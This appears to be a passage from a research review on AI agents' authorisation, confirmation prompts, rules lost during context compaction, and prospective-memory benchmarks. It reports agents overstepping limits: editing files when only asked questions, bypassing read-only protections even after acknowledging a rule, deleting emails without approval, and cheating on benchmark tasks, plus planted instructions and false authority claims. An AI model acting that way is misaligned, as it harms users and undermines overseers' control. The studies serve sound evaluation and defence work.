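In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that ties approvals to particular actions and facts. Suppose a user allows an agent to book a flight for up to $100, and the fare is $80. The system stores the limit, the fare and the resulting payment as linked entries in a graph, each with a version number. The payment entry also records which versions of the limit and the fare it was based on.

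If the fare rises to $120, the payment entry is out of date and the agent can't use it. The system recalculates the payment, finds that it exceeds the limit, and asks the user whether to raise the limit. It leaves approvals for other passengers in place unless they depend on the same fare. Just before the booking, the system checks every relevant version again and marks the permission for the booking call as used, so the agent can't use the same approval to book again.

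Some consequences need separate approval. If a customer pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change, the customer loses $152. A customer who approves the payment hasn't necessarily agreed to lose the $152, so the system asks about that too.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on 164 airline and retail tasks. The number of runs with at least one change that broke the policy or lacked authorisation fell from 75 of 492 without the system to 8 with it. Task success rose or stayed the same in five of the six combinations of model and domain, so the agents weren't just refusing to act. Two language model reviewers judged the changes, and a person settled their disagreements. The guarantee relies on developers to specify, for each tool, which facts and consequences an approval depends on.

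### How often agents go ahead without permission

The results of studies of unauthorised actions depend heavily on the standard used for what counts as authorised. Pochampally set the standard by majority vote. Three computer science students read 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The students often disagreed, and 70 of the 149 majority decisions were two to one. Ten models then judged the same scenarios. When the majority of students would not have acted, the models chose to act between 20% and 59% of the time.

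The models also asked less often when they had to do the work themselves. On 48 of the scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments. When it received the same scenarios as tasks with tools, it stopped to ask the user anything in 4.2% of runs. All ten models showed a drop, so a model's answer about whether it should ask is a poor guide to whether it will. The task version also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the drop.

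In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each case, they wrote a "contract" with the instruction, the criteria for finishing, and the actions that the source had identified as out of bounds. They expanded these cases into 286 tasks. An agent can finish each task without taking a forbidden action, but the software doesn't block forbidden actions.

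The 6,864 runs covered four models, each in three agent programs at two levels of reasoning effort. The agent took a forbidden action in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures in the task led to more breaches (23.5%) than instructions planted by an attacker (17.6%).

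Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area. However, the study did not randomly assign agents to ask, and agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easier to notice.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one in five tasks. That probably overestimates the rate in everyday use, because they built the tasks around known failures, but the score also misses any unauthorised action that isn't on a task's list. The simulated user refuses every request for a forbidden action, so the benchmark tests whether agents respect a limit, but not whether they reuse an old approval.

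Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 recorded sessions of real work with the coding agent Claude Code and cut each one off partway through. One language model then played the user and made up the tool results while the model under test continued the work. Another language model checked the transcripts against a written definition of the single behaviour forbidden in each scenario. They tested three models in three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits. Only five transcripts contained any hint that the tested model suspected an evaluation.

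In one scenario, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and any edit to a file counts as a breach. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A human reviewer disagreed with the judge in 3 of 10 sampled cases, and all three were edits to comments or documents. A definition of breach that allowed such edits would give lower rates.

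In another scenario, the agent needs to change a read-only file. The three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. An agent might reasonably assume the read-only setting was a mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with an explicit project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. With this rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions, in one case after acknowledging the rule.

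Pochampally also found that explicit rules help. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, three models scored between 97.3% and 100%. Yue had also given an explicit rule, and most of these models would probably have followed it if it had still been in their context. That makes Yue's explanation more plausible, but Kimi K3's 13 sessions show that an agent can overstep even when the rule is in its context.

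### Training agents to ask

OpenAI has trained agents to ask for confirmation since January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a policy that sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they can be undone. Without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In one of the card's examples, which is close to Yue's case, a user tells Operator to delete all emails under a certain label, and Operator selects them and asks whether to proceed.

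For the version based on its o3 model, released in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) used training data designed to teach the model when to confirm and when to refuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that it trained this successor, too, to ask before actions such as purchases and emails. All three documents report recall, the share of cases needing a confirmation in which the agent asked for one. The July card also gives new figures for the two earlier agents:

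| Agent | Recall reported at release | Recall in the July 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o (January 2025) | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 (May 2025) | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 91.0% |

ChatGPT agent did better on the most serious actions. In the test, it asked before every financial transaction and permission change, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI says the overall figure of 91.0% is too low because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures.

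At 92% recall, an agent that takes ten actions needing approval has a 57% chance of skipping at least one confirmation, assuming the misses are independent. Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI doesn't report a rate for the same models without confirmation training, so we can't tell from these figures how much the training contributed.

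Training can also leave a model too willing to act or too cautious. In Yu's airline conversations, the model first broke the rules often and then, after more training, stopped changing bookings at all.

In 2026, OpenAI began letting developers using GPT-5.4 write custom policies for when an agent asks for confirmation, to suit their tolerance for risk. OpenAI also reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did. The test doesn't measure how often a model asks before acting.

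Other developers describe similar problems. Lim and Neo quote Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, which reports "excessive proactiveness" and suspects that training on long tasks causes it. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5 in rare cases tried to get around restrictions to achieve a user's goal. Moonshot's suspicion fits the RLVP results for agents trained only on task success. Stopping to ask delays the task, and a reward for success alone gives the agent no reason to ask.

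### When people approve without reading

The main objection to confirmation rules is that people stop reading the questions. If Yue's agent had asked about each of the 200 emails separately, Yue might have approved the last 150 out of habit. The agent would still have satisfied the strict formula, because each deletion had its own approval, even though Yue hadn't considered whether to delete those 150 emails.

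The experiments above can't show how serious confirmation fatigue is, because their simulated users don't get tired. Pochampally's simulated user always said yes, and the one in AuthorizationBench followed a fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues list confirmation fatigue among the things their benchmark leaves out.

The obvious remedy is to ask less often, and it is sensible to decide when to ask by whether the action can be undone. One of Pochampally's scenarios contrasts moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. If Yue's agent had been able to move emails to the trash but not delete them permanently, it could have worked through the inbox without asking, and Yue could have reviewed the result afterwards.

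Software can also avoid asking again about things that haven't changed. Wang and colleagues tested this on recorded actions whose permissions or facts they had altered, and limited how many requests the system could make for missing approvals or facts. With four requests, their system completed 91.7% of cases safely. A version that discarded every earlier approval completed 25%, because it ran out of requests before it could act, and 75% with 16 requests. Reusing old approvals without checking for changes was worse, leading to unsafe actions in 702 cases. The limit is only a rough substitute for human patience, because a real person's answers may get worse long before they stop answering.

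Operator also has a safeguard that doesn't rely on questions. On sensitive sites such as email, it pauses when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. A similar rule might have stopped the deletions while Yue was away. But with this rule the user has to sit and watch, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

Grouping approvals saves the user time. An agent can list 200 newsletters and ask once, as Operator did with the emails under one label. This fits the strict rule as long as the approval covers only the listed emails and each deletion uses up the approval for that email. A person may still overlook a contract in a list of 200. In Wang and colleagues' airline tests, though, replacing group approvals with separate ones raised the number of unsafe runs from 6 to 18 out of 150. The customer in those tests was a language model, so fatigue can't explain the increase.

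## ConstraintRot: standing rules lost when the context is summarised

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Common windows range from about 128,000 tokens to a million. An agent's trace grows with every tool call and result, so a long task eventually fills the window. Compaction, which Yue blamed for the deleted inbox, typically starts when the context reaches 90% to 95% of the window. A model summarises the context, and the agent continues from the summary.

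The summary is meant to let the agent carry on with its work, so it can easily leave out an old ban. Suppose a shop's manager closes an account, tells the agent to issue no more refunds on it, and then has the agent work for hours on a stock report. To finish the report, the agent needs to know which files it has edited and what to do next, but not the ban. If the summary omits the ban, it is still in force, but the agent can no longer read it. The agent can recover many other lost details by reopening its files, but it has no reason to look for a ban it doesn't know about, and a ban given in conversation may not be in any file.

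### Chen's experiment

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) introduces ConstraintRot, a benchmark that measures how often summarising the context leads agents to break standing rules. Early in each scenario, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work then fills the context. Finally, the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as an email to an outside lawyer, and supplies everything the agent needs to do it. The agent responds with one tool call, and a program checks the call for the forbidden effect.

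Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models under seven conditions, totalling 1,323 episodes. Each single-model percentage below comes from 27 episodes.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
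| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after a single compaction the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes. DeepSeek and Kimi carried out the forbidden request more often after compaction than when they had never received the rule. Chen suggests that their summaries dropped the rule but presented the request as normal unfinished work. However, the difference is only six episodes for DeepSeek and three for Kimi, so it could be due to chance.

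For five of the seven models, another language model judged whether the rule had survived in each compacted context. The models violated the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it had survived, and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. These counts include episodes in which Chen planted text in the history to make losing the rule more likely. A majority vote of three judges on 81 episodes gave almost the same violation rates, 0% and 40%.

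Chen deliberately set a tight limit on the length of the summary, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. But the problem also appeared in ready-made software. With the summarising component of LangMem, a memory toolkit for agents, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%, although GLM had kept every rule in the main test.

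Long tasks may need several compactions, and each new summary is based on the last. In Chen's test, the violation rate rose to 78% after four rounds. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code's compaction prompt to compact 20 real sets of agent instructions. The summaries kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five.

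### Is the summary or the agent at fault?

Chen used GLM-5.1 to test directly whether the missing rule caused the violations, because the difference between summaries that kept the rule and summaries that lost it doesn't prove this. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the full 5,900-token history. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it had a summary from which Chen had removed the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Only the rule differed between the two summaries, so its absence must have caused the violations.

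Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *The Missing Boundary*, which tested five models on routine tasks such as sorting a mailbox. Agents overstepped their authority in none of 100 runs when the compacted context included the limits on what they could do, and in 87 of 100 when it left them out. Every run had a permitted way to finish the task. In a related test, no agent overstepped when the forbidden action was unavailable, so restricting an agent's tools still helps after it has lost the rule.

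Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it in the five tasks with company rules. The table shows the share of each pair's 15 runs that had a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good results in the main test came from its summaries. All three agents mostly kept the rules when GLM wrote the summary, but GLM broke them in 53% of runs when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. The agent also made a difference, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of runs with DeepSeek as the agent but only 33% with Claude. Chen therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the summariser causes the failure and the agent does not. Still, the choice of summariser made more difference, and a company can change its summariser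 without replacing the agent.

### Company rules and trained norms

Five of the nine tasks use rules that a company might set, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four use general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 for the norms. The largest increase was 67 points, for the rule about writing emails in English. The violation rate did not rise for disclosing the social security number or switching off audit logs.

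Models learn the general norms in training, so they don't need a reminder in the context. A company could in principle train its own rules into a model too, but this makes little sense for a rule issued this afternoon that bans refunds for one account. The four norms are also easier to keep than most temporal obligations, because a single action can show a breach. In all nine tasks, the rule applies from the moment the agent reads it. A ban that takes effect when an account closes is harder to preserve, because the summary has to include both the rule and the fact that the account has closed.

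The rule's position in the context also matters. Compaction software often leaves the system message, the developer's instructions at the start of the context, unchanged. Violations of company rules placed there did not increase. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool result. The system message is a good place for rules known in advance, but users generally can't edit it to add a ban halfway through a task.

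### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The software copies each rule into a separate store that compaction doesn't affect, and puts the exact wording back into the context after every compaction. It also checks that the new context still contains the rule. With pinning, the violation rate was 0% for all seven models, and the rule took up only about 47 tokens. The agents didn't become overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted test requests, such as emails to colleagues, with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted context.

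In Chen's comparison of four compaction methods, the worst cut off the oldest turns without rewriting anything, and 38% of its runs had violations. A method that always keeps the oldest turn, where the rule was, had none. So a method is safe if it leaves the rule's own text in place, as pinning does. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rules disappear because software rewrites the context, not because it shortens it, but Chen's results don't support that as a general explanation.

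The software has to find a rule before it can pin it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small model read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list, which the software then attached to the summary. They placed rules in histories of about 100,000 tokens from chats, tool use and online research. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, while the summaries alone kept 1% to 12% on average, depending on the type of history. However, the small model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a policy document.

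A rule in the context can also fail to stop the agent. Prompted by Yue's deleted inbox, Wang and colleagues asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and the rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one published example, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so a repeated rule would have contradicted the summary.

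Chen reports two other limits. Pinning requires a rule that someone can quote, so it doesn't cover unstated expectations. A pinned rule can also fail when a later message falsely claims the operator's authority to cancel it, because the model can't reliably tell whether the claim is true.

Pinning a rule's text is not enough when the rule's status changes during a task. After the user approves a deletion, the pinned sentence "don't delete anything until I confirm" is still in the context. If the next summary leaves out the approval, the agent will have to ask again. If the summary mentions the approval but not that the agent has already used it, the agent may delete something else. The software would also have to store the rule's state, as a monitor does.

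### Good scores with missing rules

Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal these losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on three benchmarks with tasks that take hours. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs or improve small language models. Salle and colleagues set compaction to start at different thresholds, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and about two at the highest.

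Task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers when compaction was frequent, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens up. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely filled enough context to trigger compaction, so its results are weak evidence about compaction's effect.

The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. The first summary left out 0.92 rules on average and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Part of the rise between the first and tenth summaries may come from the mix of models, because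 the GPT models summarised their context more often and lost more rules.

The missing rules don't explain the cheating in this study, because the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even lead agents to drop rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary. The study is good evidence that rules disappear during realistic work, but the evidence that agents then break them comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues.

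Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from a public collection. They used a language model to list 269 instructions still in force when compaction happened, and to check whether the next summary included them. The summaries omitted 19% of the instructions, or 24.5% according to a second judge. The omission rate was 6.2% for instructions about what to build, 35.9% for those about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% for those about what to leave alone.

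This rate of loss is much lower than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average. Those experiments mostly used smaller open models as summarisers, and placed each rule once at the start of a long history that was often unrelated to it. But even with real rules from software projects, none of their summarisers kept more than 28.6%, so the artificial histories can't fully explain the difference. The models in both studies now have stronger successors, which may keep more of the rules.

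Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the fact that the benchmarks' goals never change and the agent's work is on disk, so the agent can recover most of what the summary omits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in *CompAct-Bench*, which uses much harsher compaction. They cut the history to a tenth of its length in 200 tasks that an agent had previously solved in all three attempts. After the cut, the agent solved 56.7% of them on average across twelve summarisers. Later cuts hurt the agent more on web research, where the evidence is only in the context, but less on coding, where most of the work is already in the files. The agent always kept the original instructions, so this benchmark doesn't test whether rules survive summarisation.

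### Prohibitions can fade without compaction

A larger context window delays compaction, but a model may still stop following a prohibition that remains in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in 4,416 simulated conversations about a software fault. In the second turn, the model read a file of eight rules, which stayed in context throughout. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every answer, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a detailed report.

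Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of conversations at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule also fell, from 60% to 10%, while Gemma 4 followed all eight rules almost every time.

Gamage attributes the decline to attention, with the model giving less weight to the distant policy file as the context grows. Gamage also discusses another explanation, that each answer with an incident number gives the model an example to copy in the next answer, while an answer that correctly omits something provides no such example. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

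The title's general claim about prohibitions is also stronger than the data support. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four models, and most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell sharply, but the other prohibitions mostly held. From the start, Qwen often omitted the marker required at the end of each answer. All eight rules concern formatting, and a model might follow a ban on refunds more reliably. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at regular intervals, which resembles pinning, but none of the experiment's three conditions tested this.

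### Training the summary and the actions together

Training could help by teaching the model to write summaries that keep what matters. The usual approach lets the agent compact its history during training and rewards the whole run if the task succeeds. This reward gives the model little information about any one summary, because many later actions also affect the outcome. It also gives the model no reason to preserve a rule that doesn't affect success.

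*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, November 2026) adds a more direct signal. After compaction, the agent continues from the summary. For each token it writes, the training software calculates how likely the same model would have been to write that token with the earlier history still in its context. A good summary should give nearly the same probabilities.

Suppose the summary has dropped the ban on refunds, and a customer asks for one. The probabilities here are invented:

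| Next word | With the earlier history | With the summary | Signal: log(history ÷ summary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 0.02 | 0.60 | −3.40 |
| "decline" | 0.90 | 0.30 | +1.10 |

If the agent writes "refund", the negative signal makes that word less likely in this situation. The software also averages the differences over everything the agent writes before the next compaction and gives the summary a lower reward if the average is large. It combines both signals with the ordinary GRPO reward for completing the task.

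Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions per run:

| Training | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Task reward only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Task reward and signal for the summary | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Task reward and signal for later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| RECAP (both signals) | 62.8% | 51.1% |

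The two signals worked much better together than separately. On web research, RECAP almost matched the 63.8% scored by a model trained on task reward with a 128,000-token limit and no compaction.

Jiang and colleagues report accuracy, tool calls, tokens and summary length, but they did not measure whether rules survived. The software also restored the original task prompt after every compaction, so the agent couldn't lose any rule in it. An earlier method, *CompactionRL* (2026), comes a little closer to measuring rule survival, because its judge prompt scores summaries partly on whether they preserve "continuation-critical requirements". A ban on refunds might not count as one, since the agent can continue without it.

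RECAP's signal could teach a model to preserve rules only if training includes situations where the rules matter. If no customer asks for a refund before the next compaction, the agent may behave the same with or without the ban, in which case the signal would not penalise a summary that omits it. Repeated compaction is also a problem, because by the second compaction the "earlier history" used as the standard already contains the first summary. A rule missing from that summary may therefore be missing from the standard too.

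The signal for later actions has a different weakness. It trains the model to act as if it had read the full history. This could teach it a rule that recurs across many training tasks, but it can't restore a ban that one user stated once and the summary then dropped.

A compliance score like AgentLTL's could fill part of this gap if software computed it from the full trace. The software would still have the ban and the account closure after the agent had lost them, so a forbidden refund after the second or third compaction would lower the reward. Yu's results suggest that the training tasks would need to include permitted refunds as well as forbidden ones.

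## TriggerBench: remembering a duty that falls due later

Compaction can remove a rule from an agent's context, but an agent can also fail to act on a rule that is still there. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent on Monday that she wants a call when a blue jacket is back in stock, and on Thursday a delivery note lists the jacket. The agent would probably answer correctly if someone asked what the customer wanted, but nobody asks, so it has to connect the delivery note with Monday's request by itself.

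Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. It means carrying out an intention when the occasion arises, usually while busy with something else. The occasion can be an event, such as meeting a colleague, or a time, such as taking a pill at 21:00. Answering a question about the past uses retrospective memory, which is easier in one respect because the question indicates which fact to recall. In LTL, the customer's request is the response duty G(restocked → F called).

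### A remark, a delay and an occasion

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests prospective memory with 1,265 tasks built from 488 scenarios. In each, the user mentions something that will matter later, the conversation moves on, and then the user does something that makes it relevant. In one scenario, the user starts sharing their screen with a client at 10:27. At 11:12 they say their part is over and they are about to open their bank's website. The assistant should remind them to stop sharing first. Other scenarios involve time limits, personal rules such as a $50 cap on takeaway orders, interrupted tasks, and security checks that a programmer has temporarily switched off.

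Every scenario has a plain version and a busy version, which adds another request to the final message, such as asking how long a rent payment takes to appear. Three of the five scenario types also have a version in which no reminder is needed, for example because the user has already stopped sharing. GPT-4o judges whether each answer contains the reminder. Giving the reminder counts as correct in the first two versions and as a false alarm in the third. GPT-4o agreed with each of two human annotators on at least 93% of 104 sampled answers. Zhang and colleagues dropped scenarios in which a model could guess the reminder from the final message alone.

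| Model | Reminds (plain) | Reminds (busy) | Stays silent when no reminder is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 68.7% | 35.7% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
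| Qwen3-32B | 49.8% | 13.1% | 72.0% |

With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 almost never missed a reminder in the plain version, but it also gave one in 56% of the cases that needed none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that highly proactive models may simply remind whenever they can. Reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause, since GPT-5.2 gave about as many needless reminders without it. The instructions may have contributed, because outside the programming tasks they told every model that a heads-up is better than letting the user forget.

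The benchmark's overall score also penalizes this habit only slightly. An assistant that gave the reminder every time would score 77%, because 976 of the 1,265 tasks call for one. Only GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on scored higher.

Changing the instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. In a sample of 260 tasks, warning GPT-5.2 that false alarms were heavily penalised raised its rate of correct silence from 42% to 55%, but lowered its reminder rate in the busy version from 92% to 57%. Telling GPT-4o to remind users at the slightest hint of relevance raised its reminder rate in the busy version from 19% to 65%, but lowered its rate of correct silence from 88% to 53%.

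### Recall stays high while action declines

To separate remembering from acting, Zhang and colleagues put unrelated dialogue between the remark and the occasion, up to a total of 100,000 tokens. They either waited for a reminder or asked directly about the remark, for example "Where did you put the laptop charger?" GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions at every length. Its reminder rate fell from over 90%, when the context contained only the two relevant messages, to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. The rate for Qwen3-235B Thinking fell from 96% to 44%.

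At 40,000 tokens, the newest model in the study, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, still gave 92.6% of reminders in the plain version, compared with 51.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2 has several successors, which may handle longer delays.

The decline also depended on how closely the wording of the final message matched the earlier remark. In the scenarios about personal rules, the link can be obvious, as when the user sets a $50 limit on takeaway orders and later orders an $85 sushi platter. GPT-4o still gave about 90% of these reminders at 100,000 tokens. Reminders became much rarer in the scenarios about changed situations, time limits and interrupted tasks, where the final message almost never shares a content word with the earlier remark.

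Hard work during the delay had a similar effect. When Qwen3-235B Thinking had to solve a competition mathematics problem before a reminder was due, it gave about 76% of reminders after the shortest solutions and about 40% after the longest, which were about 50,000 tokens long.

Most of these users never asked for a reminder, so the assistant also had to work out that they would want one. When the user added a request for a heads-up, GPT-4.1's reminder rate in the changed-situation scenarios, such as the shared screen, rose from 57% to 100% in short dialogues and from 31.5% to 80.6% at 40,000 tokens. A written rule that every complaint needs an answer is closer to the explicit request, so the steepest declines probably overstate the problem for written duties. Still, even with an explicit request, the reminder rate was about 19 points lower at 40,000 tokens than in short dialogues.

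### Duties due at the end of an answer

A delay can also occur within one answer. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, ran more than 8,000 prompts on three models in March. Each main test combined a formatting rule, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase, with an extra task such as trivia, arithmetic or summarising a news article. Programs checked the format. Without the extra task, the models followed 86% to 89% of the rules. Mittal reports in the summary that adding a task cut compliance by 2% to 21%, while the detailed results show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points.

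Compliance fell most for instructions due at the end. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points for DeepSeek but did not fall for the other two, and all three continued to follow bans on particular words. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase becomes relevant only after hundreds of words about something else.

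There were only six rules of each type, so a 50-point drop is about three rules. Some failures may also come from unclear instructions. One prompt called for a rap ending with "Peace!" and no further words, then a summary of a news article. The model ended the rap with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath, which the program counted as a failure.

When Mittal put the rule under a prominent heading and repeated at the end that the model should follow it, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But this version also removed the original writing task. In a separate test with one to five rules per prompt, where only the closing reminder changed, the reminder raised compliance by an average of 1.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the model.

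These results seem to conflict with those of Gamage, who found that a prohibition faded during long conversations while requirements held. The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Mittal | Gamage |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rule appears | in the same message as the task | in a file read at the second turn |
| Length | prompts averaging under 900 tokens | conversations of up to about 35,000 tokens |
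| When a required item is due | once, in a single answer | in every answer |
| Prohibition with the clearest result | commas and chosen words (held) | bullet points (faded) |

A closing phrase due once gives the model no earlier example to copy, unlike an incident number required in every answer. Bullet points are also a natural way to write an incident report, so banning them works against a stronger habit than banning a few chosen words. The results are therefore compatible.

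### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) came closer to an agent's working conditions. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how ageing affects prospective memory. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it picks an everyday activity and checks a menu, which also contains decoys, for any errands that are due. The 81 scored errands include taking medication at 21:00 and booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some depend on information that the agent sees only if it checks a source such as an inbox, and later messages cancel or reschedule others. The clock moves only when the agent takes a step, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can meet a deadline in real time.

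The best setup let agents choose whether to receive regular prompts to check for news. Its F1 score averaged 65.1% across eight models, with GPT-5.4 reaching 79.1%. Automatic prompts every 30 minutes lowered the average from 60.0% with no special setup to 57.8%. They also raised the number of needless actions across the eight models from 199 to 489. No setup averaged above 50% on errands carried over from an earlier day or on those that a later message had changed.

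### Pro-Memory: storing the intention apart from the decision

One remedy is to search the history for relevant messages, but the final message is often a poor search query. In TriggerBench's scenarios about time limits, a standard search found the original remark in 57% of cases in the plain version and 15% in the busy version.

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, published a different remedy in November. Their system, Pro-Memory, keeps a list of pending intentions and decides separately, at each step, whether to act on any of them. Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once a manager approves them:

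1. Pro-Memory records the goal, the condition (approval), whether the task is one-off or recurring, and a link to the user's message.
2. A colleague discusses revisions to the slides. The topic matches, but the condition hasn't been met, so Pro-Memory waits.
3. The approval arrives. Pro-Memory compares it with the original request and proposes sharing the slides. If a fact were missing, it could look it up first.
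4. The agent shares the slides, and only then does the software remove the intention from the list.

Pro-Memory also removes an intention if the user cancels it. In one PM-Bench run, the user cancelled a planned call to an insurance desk. Pro-Memory dropped the call, while a system that retrieved related memories proposed it again later. Pro-Memory's list of intentions works much like a monitor's record of open duties, but a language model judges whether each condition holds and can make the same kinds of mistakes as TRAC's labeller.

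Bei and colleagues compared Pro-Memory with six other memory systems on PM-Bench:

| Model | F1, no memory system | F1, best rival | F1, Pro-Memory | Missed errands, no memory system → Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% | 56.8% → 24.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 45.7% → 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% | 58.0% → 37.0% |
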